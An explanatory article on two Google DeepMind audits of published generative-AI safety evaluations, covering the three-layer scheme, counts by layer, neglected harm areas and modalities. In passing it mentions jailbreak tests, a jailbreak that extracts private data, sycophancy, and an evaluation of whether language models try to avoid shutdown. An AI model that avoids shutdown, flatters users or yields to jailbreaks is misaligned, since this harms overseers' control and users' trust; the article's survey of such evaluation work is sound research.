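# Surveys of AI safety evaluations: why most test the model and few test its effects on people and society

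## What a safety evaluation is and the three layers it can test

A safety evaluation measures the harm that an AI system could do or has done. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions scored by software. Others are experiments with volunteers, or studies of how an industry changes after its workers adopt a new tool. Developers, regulators and civil society groups increasingly prioritized these evaluations in 2023, as generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, came into wide use.

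Since then, several groups of researchers have collected the published evaluations and sorted them by what they test. The best-known scheme comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), and has three layers: the model by itself, the people who use it, and the society around them. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary for general readers, reported that 85.6% of the evaluations covered the model, 9.1% its users and 5.3% society.

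Weidinger and colleagues define an evaluation broadly. It can be a dataset of inputs with a metric for scoring the outputs, or it can involve applying a method to a particular system, such as a user study or red teaming. In red teaming, testers attack a system to see what harmful output they can get out of it. An evaluation may be exploratory, as when researchers probe a chatbot on eating disorders without a fixed hypothesis, or it may measure one thing they chose beforehand.

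### From a harm to a verdict

In a directed evaluation, researchers choose a harm, turn it into something they can observe, measure that, and judge the result. Bias, for example, is too broad to measure directly, so a team might settle on how strongly an image generator links occupations to genders. It would request many pictures of nurses, count how many of the figures look female, and decide whether the proportion is acceptable. Another team could reasonably make different choices at every step.

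No developer can test for every harm, so much depends on which harms it chooses. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind makes this choice. Its teams try to foresee the harms a new model could do, watch for incidents with models already in use, and set priorities based on company policy and commitments to outsiders such as the White House. For the 2023 review, Weidinger and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six areas.

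| Harm area | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | Misrepresenting groups of people; offensive or hateful content | An image generator draws only Christian churches when a user requests "a house of worship" |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content that leads people to false beliefs | A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon misled several news outlets, and the US stock market briefly fell |
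| Information and safety | Leaking or inferring private or hazardous information | A model reproduces private images from its training data |
| Malicious use | Making fraud, weapons or disinformation campaigns cheaper and easier | A scammer imitates the voice of someone the victim trusts |
| Human autonomy and integrity | Undermining people's agency; using their likeness or work without consent | A chatbot becomes a trusted partner to a person and nudges them into unsafe behaviour |
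| Socioeconomic and environmental | Deepening inequality; damage to employment, innovation or nature | Companies have workers label training data at scale without fair pay |

The list combines earlier taxonomies and overviews, including one by Solaiman and colleagues. It covers both harms that had occurred by 2023 and harms that researchers only expected. For example, the voice scam was a real case, but another example under information and safety, a model that explains how to make a novel biological hazard, was hypothetical.

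Turning a harm into something observable can go wrong in many ways. Weidinger and colleagues recount a critique of tests for harmful stereotypes in language models. The tests measured how strongly a model associated certain pairs of words, but some pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", were innocuous. A score that combines these with real slurs on a group is a poor measure of stereotyping. Such a test lacks internal validity because it does not measure what it is meant to measure. External validity concerns whether a result holds outside the test, with other users and in other settings, and an evaluation can have one kind of validity without the other.

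A number alone also doesn't establish whether a system is safe enough. An error rate that is acceptable for a creative writing tool could be too high for a news application, because its readers take the answers as fact. Weidinger and colleagues argue that expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the affected groups should set the threshold.

### Why the model alone is not enough

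The argument for evaluating more than the model comes largely from system safety, a branch of safety engineering. Older safety methods were developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in confined settings. Engineers worked out how each part of a process could fail, then combined those assessments to judge the whole. This works if the parts behave the same separately as together and if their interactions are simple and well understood. Neither condition is likely to hold when people and software interact freely.

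Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has developed this criticism since the 1990s. *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on her work, quotes one of her books, in which she calls safety "a system property, not a component property". In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she therefore argues that explanations of accidents should cover social and organisational structures as well as machinery.

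In *Safety-III*, Leveson gives the example of a person firing a gun in an empty desert, pointed away from themselves, which is both reliable and safe. In a crowded mall, the gun works just as well, but firing it is no longer safe. Her hospital example is closer to the problem with AI. A laboratory can make mistakes in analysing a specimen, but the errors that are hardest to prevent come from flawed communication between the laboratory and the physician. An inspector who examined only the laboratory's procedures would miss those errors. Leveson considers the study of components necessary but thinks it leaves out their interactions.

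Applied to AI, the argument is that whether a model's output causes harm depends on who receives it and what they do next. A wrong drug dose in a chatbot's answer may injure a patient who takes it without checking, but not an editor who checks the answer. The three layers borrow only part of Leveson's approach. Her engineers start from the losses they want to prevent and trace the scenarios that could lead to them, whereas the three layers classify evaluations by what they test. A team could run a test at each layer and still not know how the results connect, and Weidinger and colleagues give much more guidance on obtaining results than on combining them.

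Machine-learning researchers tested models out of context well before chatbots were in wide use. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, 31 reported statistical significance and 26 gave error bars. The team found no fairness analyses. Such tests help researchers judge whether a learning algorithm generalises. They help much less in deciding whether to use a model in a particular hospital or school, because they leave out the setting. The review covered ordinary research papers, so its findings bear only indirectly on safety evaluation.

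### What each layer targets

The **capability layer** covers every test of a model or its technical parts, including the training data and the filters that developers put around the model. The name is a little misleading because "capability" in debates about AI risk often means a dangerous skill, such as writing code for a cyberattack. This layer includes tests for such skills, but also tests for stereotypes in images, toxic language, factual errors and weaker performance in languages other than English, as well as measurements of the energy a model uses to produce an answer. One example is Google DeepMind's testing of its Gemini models with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias that Weidinger and colleagues mention in the 2024 report.

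Evaluators test this layer in three main ways: human raters judge outputs against a set of criteria, testers attack the system, or a benchmark scores it on a fixed set of tasks. Benchmarks are comparatively cheap, and developers can rerun them throughout training and use them to compare models. But they are narrow, and a model may do well on one benchmark and badly on another that supposedly measures the same thing. A score also loses its value as evidence once developers start to train towards it. Better benchmarks would ease these problems but not the more basic one, which is that they measure only the system's output.

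Evaluations at the **human interaction layer** study people, rather than just involving them. When raters mark outputs as offensive, the result describes the model, but a survey of how hours of exposure to such material have affected the raters belongs to this layer. Researchers at this layer run controlled behavioural experiments, observe how people use a particular product, or monitor the records of a deployed system. They may look for overreliance, differences between groups of users, or the obstacles a person meets when trying to misuse a model.

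These methods also have limitations. A tightly controlled experiment can isolate the cause of an effect, but it may not resemble real use. Monitoring records how people actually use a system, though it rarely shows what caused a change. Small samples miss small effects, and some effects, such as emotional dependence, may appear only after months. Studies of individual users also cannot detect effects across a population, such as people's writing becoming more alike when millions consult the same system.

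Effects of that sort belong to the **systemic impact layer**, which covers institutions, the economy, society and the natural environment. It also includes smaller systems, such as the way a hospital provides care. Researchers can follow a pilot or a staged release, assess impacts before or after deployment, or build forecasts and simulations. Each method has a known weakness. A benefit or harm that appears in a pilot may vanish when everyone adopts the tool. Assessments made after deployment come too late to shape the model. A forecast can show that AI overlaps with a worker's tasks without showing whether the worker becomes more productive or loses the job. Because so much else in an economy changes at the same time, developers often cannot determine from findings at this layer which feature of which model to fix, and they need the lower-level tests to find out.

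Weidinger and Isaac also divide the work among different organisations. They consider model developers well placed to test capabilities, expect application developers and public authorities to provide evidence about users, and think broader public stakeholders are best placed to assess effects on society.

### Misinformation at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues apply all three layers to one harm area, misinformation. At the capability layer, evaluators would record how often a model's statements are false. TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, measures how often a language model gives false answers that it learned by imitating human writing. Other methods check statements against Wikipedia, or have raters record whether an identifiable source supports them, although that source may itself be unreliable.

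Whether an output is false is a poor measure of whether it misleads people. A generated video of a cat scuba diving is false but fools nobody. And people often spread misinformation by attaching a genuine picture to a false claim, which a test for fabricated images would miss.

To measure effects on belief, researchers have to study people. At the human interaction layer, they would show outputs to participants and record whether they can tell synthetic content from real, whether they accept the false claims, and whether their views change afterwards. By 2023, several such studies had found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. Researchers would also want to record whether participants start to doubt true claims. Labels can have an unwanted effect that testing the model would not reveal. When a platform marks some items as fake, readers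 may take the unmarked ones as more accurate than they otherwise would.

Evaluations at the systemic impact layer measure things like public trust in news media, which researchers can track through population surveys, or the share of false and synthetic material in what a country reads and watches. Allen and colleagues measured the prevalence of fake news across mobile, desktop and television use in the United States, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest extending this approach to synthetic content. Another study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system, to test whether people contribute less to a shared store of knowledge once they can ask a machine. Researchers can make measurements like these only after a system has spread.

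Results can improve at one layer while staying the same or getting worse at the others. A new model could make half as many false statements as the old one, but if its users trust it more and check its answers less often, they could end up with as many false beliefs as before. Trust in the press could fall over the same period for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Where one layer shades into the next

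Weidinger and colleagues say that the boundaries between layers are gradual. Red teaming normally tests the model, but it yields evidence about human interaction if the evaluator studies how hard the attackers found the task. Another reader might classify some cases in their misinformation example differently. They discuss under capability a benchmark of how well people tell real images from generated ones, while noting that it targets an outcome at the level of use. They put tests of watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in generated content, under systemic impact, although these tests examine the technology itself.

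The layers also influence each other. For instance, the opinions and backgrounds of the people who annotate data affect the behaviour of the models that developers adapt with that data.

The authors do not rank the layers by importance or treat them as stages. Before a model is finished, one team can inspect its training data while psychologists study why people believe false claims and economists examine the effects of a comparable older technology. But anyone who counts evaluations by layer has to label each one, including those that fall between two layers.

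## The 2023 and 2024 repository audits and their count by layer

The figure of 85.6% comes from a list of published evaluations that researchers at Google DeepMind labelled by layer and counted. Weidinger and colleagues published the first count in October 2023. A year later, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) presented a longer list, built with a systematic search. All 13 of the first paper's authors are among the second's 16, so the second audit extends the first and is not an independent check on it.

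### How the team found the evaluations

For the 2023 audit, Weidinger and colleagues pooled every safety benchmark and evaluation method that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. The paper describes no database search, and they did not assume that their list was complete. Pooling is a quick way to build a long list, but the list depends on what the contributors happen to read. People at an AI lab probably hear about a new toxicity benchmark sooner than about a field study in an economics journal.

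The 2024 audit was more methodical. The team searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of major AI policy organisations. They combined keywords for the harm areas with the names of well-known models, such as GPT, DALL-E, Llama and Claude, and with general terms. The general terms included "social impact", "impact assessment" and "human-computer interaction", which studies of users and society would use. The small number of such studies in the results is therefore not simply due to searching only for benchmarks.

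The team then reviewed the same models' technical documentation and system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. They also followed citations to find evaluations that their keyword search had missed. Finally, they invited the wider machine-learning community to submit evaluations through an online form and compared the submissions with their existing list.

### What the team included

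The 2024 list was limited to academic papers and online reports published between 1 January 2018 and 15 December 2023. Each had to contain an evaluation in the broad sense defined earlier and report results for a generative AI system. The 2023 audit had the same rules but no starting date.

The requirement for results excludes methods that would suit generative AI but nobody had yet tried on it. For example, the team knew of a dataset for detecting religious hate speech in YouTube videos but left it out because no publication had applied it to a generative system. Surveys of public trust in the news would also count only once someone had used them to study generative AI. The audits therefore record only what researchers had done with these systems by late 2023.

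The rules are otherwise broad, and the team's open repository includes some tests that were not originally about safety. For example, PubMedQA is a set of questions about biomedical research, and XL-Sum measures how well a model summarises news articles in many languages. The team presumably counted PubMedQA because some biomedical knowledge is hazardous, and XL-Sum because a model that works badly in some languages treats their speakers unequally. At least a dozen entries are of this kind, all at the capability layer, but removing a dozen of them would lower the repository's capability share by less than one percentage point.

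### How they labelled each entry

In 2023, the team labelled every evaluation by harm area, layer, and output modality, such as text or images. In 2024, they added a label for method and recorded the evaluation's modality separately from the model's, because a text-only test can be run on a model that also handles images. Modality was the hardest label to assign. A study of carbon emissions or the labour market has no obvious modality, so Rauh and colleagues used the type of output the AI system produces.

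Three entries show how the labels work. TruthfulQA, the benchmark of false answers described earlier, tests a model with fixed questions and involves no users. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, examines how writing with the help of a model that favours one side affects people's opinions. *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, a 2023 report by the consulting firm McKinsey, is an economic forecast.

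| Entry | Method | Harm area | Modality of the model | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Benchmarking | Misinformation | Text | Capability |
| Co-writing experiment | User research or behavioural experiment | Human autonomy and integrity | Text | Human interaction |
| McKinsey report | Forecast or simulation | Socioeconomic and environmental | Multimodal | Systemic impact |

Other cases are less clear, and the repository does not always label them consistently. It has two entries for outside experts' red teaming of OpenAI's GPT-4. Both use the same method, but the entry for "disallowed prompts" is labelled human interaction and the one for "sensitive prompts" is labelled capability. Two experiments on the value of AI at work, both in the socioeconomic area, are also in different layers. The one on programmers who use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, is under human interaction,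 while *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* is under systemic impact.

The oddest case is *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Weidinger and colleagues cite productivity research by Brynjolfsson's team as an example of evaluation at the systemic impact layer, but the repository lists *Generative AI at Work* under human interaction, with representation and toxicity as its harm area. The method sections of the two audits don't include how often two people labelling the same entry agreed, so it is hard to know how common such cases are.

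Still, errors of this kind would have to be very common to change the overall result. In principle, an evaluation at the human interaction layer needs human participants or records of people using the system, yet four of the repository's 28 entries at this layer use benchmarking or adversarial testing. Moving all four to the capability layer would reduce the human interaction share from 11.2% to 9.6%. A few entries might also move the other way, such as a user study of how image generators represent South Asia, which is labeled capability.

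### The count by layer

Weidinger and colleagues show the 2023 split in a chart, and Weidinger and Isaac give the percentages quoted earlier. Neither publication states the total behind them. The percentages would fit 160, 17 and 10 evaluations out of 187, but they would also fit 179, 19 and 11 out of 209. (Anyone who consults the 2023 preprint should know that its short list of gaps swaps two descriptions. The text under "context gap" is about modalities, and the text under "multimodal gap" is about layers. The charts and the discussion that follows have them the right way round.)

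Rauh and colleagues write that they reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found the same pattern. They show the split by layer in a chart but give no percentages in the text. The repository allows a more exact count because each row has a layer label and a date, either 10 October 2023 (the first audit's cut-off) or 15 December 2023 (the second's).

| Source of the count | Capability | Human interaction | Systemic impact | Total |
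|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published shares, 2023 | 85.6% | 9.1% | 5.3% | Not stated |
| Repository rows dated 10 October 2023 | 172 (86.4%) | 18 (9.0%) | 9 (4.5%) | 199 |
| Repository rows dated 15 December 2023 | 34 (66.7%) | 10 (19.6%) | 5 (9.8%) | 51 |
| All repository rows | 206 (82.4%) | 28 (11.2%) | 14 (5.6%) | 250 |

Two of the later rows have the word "Image" where the layer should be, so the layers add up to 248. Both rows are benchmarks of image generators and almost certainly belong to the capability layer, which would bring its share of the whole repository to 83.2%.

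The repository does not match the papers perfectly. Its earlier rows include 83 evaluations of representation and toxicity, the same number that Weidinger and colleagues report, but their shares by layer differ slightly from the published ones. For the second audit, Rauh and colleagues report 95 evaluations in this area, while the repository has 101. The team may have corrected some labels or added rows after finishing the analysis. These differences are too small to change the conclusion that more than four in five evaluations tested the model alone.

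About 29% of the rows added in the second audit concern users or society, compared with about 14% of the earlier rows. This may be because more of these studies came out in late 2023, but at least some of the additions were older. For example, the first audit could have included a 2022 paper on gender bias in job advertisements written by GPT-3. The first audit therefore probably missed studies of users and society more often than it missed benchmarks, and 85.6% was probably a slight overestimate of the model's share. The evidence is weak because there were only 51 new rows. Two-thirds of these were still tests of the model.

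Evaluations of representation and toxicity make up 40% of the repository, and nearly all of them test the model alone. Without them, the capability share would be about 74%. Rauh and colleagues note that evaluations of users and society are more common for human autonomy and for socioeconomic and environmental harms. These two areas account for just over half of all the evaluations at the upper layers.

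The team also often split a long document into several evaluations, with one row for each harm it tested. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow has five rows, covering misinformation, stereotypes, hate and harassment, unequal performance, and the chatbot's tendency to present itself as human. All five are at the capability layer. A study of users normally has one row, regardless of its length or number of participants. The percentages therefore reflect the number of tests at each layer, not how much money or effort went into them.

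### Why so many evaluations test the model

The audits count evaluations and do not test what caused the pattern, but the papers offer several explanations. One that appears in both is the documents developers publish when they launch a model, which report many evaluations at once, most of them tests of capabilities.

The repository partly supports this explanation. At least 20 rows have a particular model's system card, technical report or launch paper in their titles, and all are at the capability layer. But removing these rows would only reduce the capability share from 82% to about 81%. Launch documents may have more influence than this suggests, since developers also report results on benchmarks that have their own rows. Even so, most of the tests in the repository come from ordinary research papers, so developers' habits can't be the whole explanation.

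Rauh and colleagues also mention access. Developers of proprietary models usually keep their training data and filters private but let outsiders send requests to the finished model through a public interface and read its answers. This allows black-box testing, in which the tester sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. Access is a good explanation for why researchers examine a model's outputs more often than its training data, but a weaker one for the shortage of user studies, because researchers could use the same interface to test the model with volunteers. Limited access probably hinders user research most in studies of everyday use, which need conversation records that the company holds.

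A third explanation is habit. According to Rauh and colleagues, AI practitioners know automated benchmarks well and prefer them. About 150 of the 250 rows in the repository are benchmarks. Benchmarks also tend to be reused. In 2019, Huang and colleagues introduced a test of whether a model writes more positively about some groups than others. The GPT-3 paper included a modified version of the analysis, citing their work. DeepMind then ran the analysis on its Gopher model with a larger set of prompts, and Google later drew on the Gopher prompts to test PaLM 2 for toxic language in several languages. Such reuse is especially common when developers have little time before a launch. A study with volunteers is much harder to reuse because researchers must recruit new participants for each model.

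This habit may come from a belief that evaluators can judge a system without looking at its setting. Rauh and colleagues consider this assumption widespread in machine learning and compare their result with what Hutchinson and colleagues found in ordinary research papers. The comparison suggests that the shortage of contextual evaluation is older than generative AI and not specific to safety.

General-purpose models such as chatbots are also harder to test with their eventual users, because developers don't know before release who will use them or for what. A hospital that buys a system for reading scans knows both, and can test it with those people. Rauh and colleagues suggest that developers of general-purpose models work through hypothetical uses, starting with the riskiest, by mapping the steps a person would take to get something done with the product. They add that this cannot replace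 evaluating how people really use the system after release.

The authors argue that human-computer interaction, behavioural science, ethnography and economics already have established ways to study users and institutions, and that researchers have applied some of them to generative AI. They think the shortage is of money, staff and cooperation between fields, rather than of suitable methods. They propose, among other things, hiring from more disciplines, seed funding for new approaches, and long-term partnerships with outside experts, all of which take time and resources to set up.

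Tests of the model, by contrast, were becoming easier to run at the time of the audits, because researchers had started to use language models to write prompts that provoke harmful answers and to judge the responses. Rauh and colleagues welcome this as a quick way to test for more kinds of harm, but note that it works best for unsafe outputs and is of little help in testing for harms that arise during use or after wide deployment. Some social scientists had proposed replacing human participants with simulated ones, but Weidinger and colleagues considered this too immature in 2023 to inform decisions about real systems. If automation mainly helps with testing the model, the imbalance in the count could grow even while research on users and society increases.

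### What the authors say about the limits of their list

For the 2024 audit, Rauh and colleagues searched only for publications in English. They acknowledge that this and other limits on the search may have made them miss evaluations, but they do not estimate how many or whether the missing ones would be spread differently across the layers. The audit contains no evidence on whether work in Chinese or Spanish has a different balance, though there is no obvious reason to expect a very different one.

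The team also did no quality control. A careful experiment and a poorly designed set of questions each count as one evaluation, and the team did not check whether studies with human participants had collected their data ethically. They warn that inclusion in the repository is not an endorsement. This applies to every layer, so the few studies at the human interaction layer are not necessarily good ones.

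Everyone who wrote the two papers worked at Google DeepMind, which develops some of the models in the repository. Rauh and colleagues don't discuss this as a limitation. They do say that they come from Western industrialised countries, mostly in Europe or the United States, and that this may have shaped how they searched and what they considered relevant. They tried to limit the effect with clear inclusion rules and several rounds of peer review, and they call on teams with other perspectives to do similar work. The same group also designed the three-layer scheme, applied it, and argued in both papers for more evaluation at the upper layers. This doesn't make the count wrong, and they also criticise their own company's tests, but readers would have more reason to trust the labels if an outside team had assigned them too.

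The cut-off date probably affects the upper layers more than the capability layer, because a team can run a benchmark within days of a model's release, while studies of users and society can take months or years. Chatbots had been in wide use for only about a year when the second audit closed, so some slower studies already under way would not yet have appeared. The public list also excludes evaluations that companies ran but did not publish. Rauh and colleagues say that where they found no evaluations, it may be because nobody assessed the harm or because nobody reported the assessment.

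### What became of the repository

In October 2023, Weidinger and Isaac invited readers to add evaluations to the repository through a public form. Both papers propose making it a continually updated resource to which developers of evaluations could contribute. The second audit added 51 rows. No row is dated after 15 December 2023, although Rauh and colleagues published their paper in October 2024.

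Other researchers have treated the repository as a snapshot. The Allen Institute for AI's *Risk & Harms Evaluation Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue for model developers, recommends a "safety evaluation repository", apparently this one, to readers who need more than its own short selection, and describes it as covering all modalities and harms "as of late 2023". In July 2025, *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* still put the number of known AI safety evaluations at more than 200, the total Rauh and colleagues gave for 2023, although the true number must have been considerably higher by then.

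*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement between the people who label data for language models, presents the three layers as a framework for evaluating the safety of generative AI. But nobody appears to have repeated the audit with the same rules and labels. As of October 2026, the most recent count by layer was therefore still the one that closed in December 2023, before most of the models now in use existed.

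## Which harms and output types the audits found neglected

In the 2023 audit, 75% of the evaluations targeted text. Both audits found only four evaluations of audio output and none of video. The repository has 101 rows on representation and toxicity but only 13 on socioeconomic and environmental harms.

### How many evaluations each harm area has

| Harm area | Rows from the first audit | Rows added by the second | All rows | Rows at the upper layers |
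|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | 83 | 18 | 101 | 3 |
| Misinformation | 43 | 7 | 50 | 10 |
| Information and safety | 31 | 4 | 35 | 1 |
| Human autonomy and integrity | 9 | 11 | 20 | 13 |
| Malicious use | 12 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 11 | 2 | 13 | 9 |
| Several areas or other | 10 | 7 | 17 | 4 |

The three smallest areas together have 47 rows, less than a fifth of the repository. Studies of users or society make up nearly two-thirds of the rows in one of these areas, autonomy, and more than two-thirds in another, socioeconomic harms, compared with 3% for representation and toxicity. This is partly because a lost job or an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, unlike a stereotyped picture, isn't visible in a model's output. Filling these areas with automated tests would therefore narrow the risk coverage gap but widen the context gap.

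Some areas are also covered more narrowly than their totals suggest. Weidinger and colleagues divide malicious use into influence operations, fraud, defamation and security threats such as cyberattacks. But at least seven of the 14 rows in this area list tests of whether someone can get past a model's safeguards, often with a "jailbreak", a prompt that makes the model ignore its safety training. A successful jailbreak is a warning sign for all four kinds of misuse, but it doesn't show how much the model would help a fraudster who already has other tools.

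In the socioeconomic area, all four tests that examine only the model measure energy use or carbon emissions. The taxonomy also lists insecure work, exploitation of the people who label data, and damage to creative industries. A model's outputs contain almost no evidence about these harms, so researchers would have to study workers or markets.

The human autonomy area grew the most between the audits in relative terms, from nine rows to 20, and eight of the 11 new rows are studies of users or society. Only seven of the 20 rows are tests of a model alone. One covers sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and another covers whether DeepMind's Sparrow presents itself as human. At least two others concern the AI system's independence, including one on whether language models try to avoid being shut down. They fit in this area because Weidinger and colleagues define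 it to include the circumvention of human control.

Model-only tests of manipulation, companionship and emotional dependence could go further. An evaluator could write a conversation with a lonely user and record whether the model flatters them, discourages them from seeing friends, or pressures them to stay when they want to leave. This would show how the model behaves, but user studies would be needed to find out whether people become dependent on such a model. No later audit appears to have counted tests of this kind, so it is unclear how much they had narrowed the gap by 2026.

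The autonomy area also covers the use of someone's likeness without consent, but none of its 20 rows tests a dedicated image or audio generator, and 19 test text-only models. Each row has only one harm label, so an area can look emptier than it is. For example, a test of how OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 handles public figures is relevant here, but the team labelled it as misinformation.

### Why the audits name different neglected areas

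Each paper names three harm areas as especially short of evaluations. Both papers include human autonomy and socioeconomic harms. The third area is information and safety harms in the 2023 paper and malicious use in the 2024 paper.

The change can't be due to new entries. Among the rows from the first audit, information and safety already had 31 evaluations and malicious use only 12. The second audit added four to information and safety and two to malicious use. By number of evaluations, malicious use should have been on the list of neglected harms both times.

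It seems unlikely that the team moved enough entries between the two areas after publishing the first paper to change which was smaller. At least ten would have had to move for information and safety to have been the smaller area originally, and the repository's earlier rows otherwise match the first paper fairly well. Some entries may still have moved, as the boundary is unclear. For example, the repository lists a jailbreak that extracts private data under information and safety, but several other jailbreaks under malicious use.

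A difference in judgement is more plausible. At least ten of the 31 early rows in information and safety are general question sets on science and medicine, or collections of photographs of faces and places. Developers used them to test, for instance, whether a model could identify a person from a photograph. A reader who wanted tests built specifically for privacy leaks or hazardous information could reasonably consider the area poorly covered. Only the 2024 list fits the numbers. Alternatively, the 2023 list could contain a mistake, since two of its other descriptions are swapped.

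Weidinger and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that a harm area without evaluations "cannot currently be evaluated in generative AI systems". Their rules excluded any method that nobody had yet applied to such a system, even if it would have worked. In the second paper, Rauh and colleagues conclude more carefully that practitioners have no ready-made tools for some combinations of harm and modality, and that these harms often go unassessed or the assessments go unreported.

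### Gender and occupation as a measure of bias

Even representation harms, the best-covered area, has large gaps. In 2023, 17% of the 83 evaluations in this area measured associations between occupations and binary gender. In 2024, Rauh and colleagues reported 23% of 95 evaluations, although a footnote gives the number as 21, which would be 22%.

These percentages include tests that also cover other groups or stereotypes. In both audits, only six evaluations looked exclusively at gender and occupation. Weidinger and Isaac exaggerate in telling general readers that evaluations "typically" define representation harms in this way. Still, the share is large for one narrow stereotype, since the area also includes toxic language, poor performance in some languages, and the misrepresentation of whole cultures.

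Several other benchmarks of discrimination consider only binary gender or skin colour. Rauh and colleagues say these tests leave out disability, age, religion, nationality and socioeconomic status, though they acknowledge that some recent work covers more characteristics. The repository has a few examples, including a study of language models from the perspective of disabled people and one of how image generators depict people who are not cisgender.

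The focus on occupations owes much to two 2018 benchmarks, Winogender and WinoBias. Both test coreference resolution, the task of working out which person or thing a word refers to. In the sentence "The mechanic called the customer because she had finished the repair," "she" refers to the mechanic, but a system that associates mechanics with men may pick the customer. If the system makes more mistakes when the mechanic is a woman than when the mechanic is a man, gender has influenced its answers.

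A narrow test made sense for that task. Developers of large language models later adopted the two benchmarks as general measures of social bias, because each gives a number for how strongly a model links gender to occupation. A model can do well on both and still produce slurs about a religion or write worse answers for speakers of a minority dialect.

Researchers then applied the same idea to images. According to Rauh and colleagues, the two benchmarks inspired some of the tests in the system card for DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. Other researchers built new tests for image generators that also measured bias by gender and occupation.

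It is harder to show that the text benchmarks influenced these newer tests. In the first paper, Weidinger and colleagues write only that this seems to have happened. The second paper states it more firmly but adds no evidence from the tests' designers, who might have chosen occupations anyway, since "a photo of a doctor" is an obvious request to make of an image generator. Rauh and colleagues recommend documenting how evaluations spread from one use to another, which would help settle such questions.

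### Text, images and sound

The 75% figure for text comes from sorting evaluations by output, so a test in which a model describes a photograph in words counts as text. Sorting by the type of model tested instead puts 173 of the 250 rows, or 69%, under text-only models.

| Harm area | Text-only models | Image models | Multimodal models | Audio models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | 63 | 21 | 17 | 0 |
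| Misinformation | 36 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Information and safety | 22 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Human autonomy and integrity | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Malicious use | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Several areas or other | 14 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Images are the best-covered output type after text, but more than half of the image entries concern representation and toxicity. Text evaluations also focus most on bias and offensive language.

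Of the four audio evaluations, one tests whether MusicLM, Google's music generator, reproduces recordings from its training data. Two deal with telling synthetic audio from real, and the last measures how much energy audio models use. None examines whether a voice generator produces hateful speech or imitates a real person without permission.

The audits also found no test of whether audio generators work equally well in different dialects. Rauh and colleagues expect that they don't, because some voices and dialects are probably overrepresented in the training data. Researchers had already documented such differences in speech recognition, and the repository includes two evaluations of this kind, but these test how well a system understands people rather than how well it generates speech.

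The small number of audio evaluations seems to reflect a real shortage. The second audit searched by name for four well-known audio models (Whisper, Voicebox, MusicGen and MusicLM) but added no audio evaluations to the four from the first audit. The finding for video is less secure because the search didn't name any models that generate video, although the more general search terms or the public submission form could still have turned up a video evaluation.

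Convincing audio generators were already available in 2023, so a lack of systems to test doesn't fully explain the gap. Rauh and colleagues suggest that text received more attention because language models were the first to spread widely. They stress that nobody had compared the output types and found text to be the most dangerous.

Output types other than text probably need their own tests. People remember images better than text, so a violent picture may do more lasting harm than a written description of the same scene. Images also require choices that text can leave open. A chatbot asked about weddings can mention several traditions, but an image generator has to draw particular people in particular clothes.

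Text combined with images or video can be harmful even if each part is harmless alone. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless under a picture of a skunk but may be harassment under a picture of a group of people. Ordinary footage of a military exercise becomes misinformation if someone adds a fictional report of an invasion. Tests that check each part separately would miss these harms. Multimodal systems may also be easier to attack, because developers have built fewer safeguards for them and researchers have spent less time looking for weaknesses.

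### Adapting text tests to other modalities

Both papers propose quick ways to use existing text tests on other kinds of output. The simplest is to reuse the test's questions or its scoring method. This saves work and gives developers a common standard, but it can also spread a narrow measure, as happened with gender and occupation tests.

A reused test can also be invalid in its new setting. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of hate speech detectors, which developers usually train on conversations between people, often from social media. Few datasets show how hate speech arises between a person and an AI system, so a low score from such a detector could give developers false confidence. The researchers recommend checking what a test was originally for and how the new use differs, and they often prefer to use the old test as a model for a new one.

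The second proposal is to turn other outputs into text or still images. An evaluator could transcribe speech with speech recognition, describe a generated image with captioning software, or split a video into still images. Existing text or image tests could then check the result for threats, slurs or false claims. This is a sensible first step for harms in the words themselves.

A transcript omits tone of voice, so "What a lovely accent" reads the same whether the speaker meant it as a compliment or an insult. It also omits the voice itself. If a model produces an innocent sentence in the voice of a politician who never agreed to it, the harm lies in the imitation, which a test of the transcript would miss.

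The conversion software can introduce its own errors. Rauh and colleagues describe a captioning system that tends to assume people on motorcycles are men. An evaluator who uses it to check an image generator for gender bias would partly measure the captioner's bias. Speech recognition has a similar problem with dialects. If transcription software makes more mistakes in one dialect, a team testing whether a voice generator treats speakers of that dialect worse could blame the generator for those mistakes.

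The third proposal is to have AI models write the tests or grade the answers. This kind of automation was already making tests of the model easier to run. OpenAI did something similar when it helped train GPT-4 using a copy of the model that was given a set of safety criteria. Model graders can also spare human raters from reading disturbing material. When Rauh and colleagues wrote their paper, such work was largely limited to text, but they thought it could extend to other modalities.

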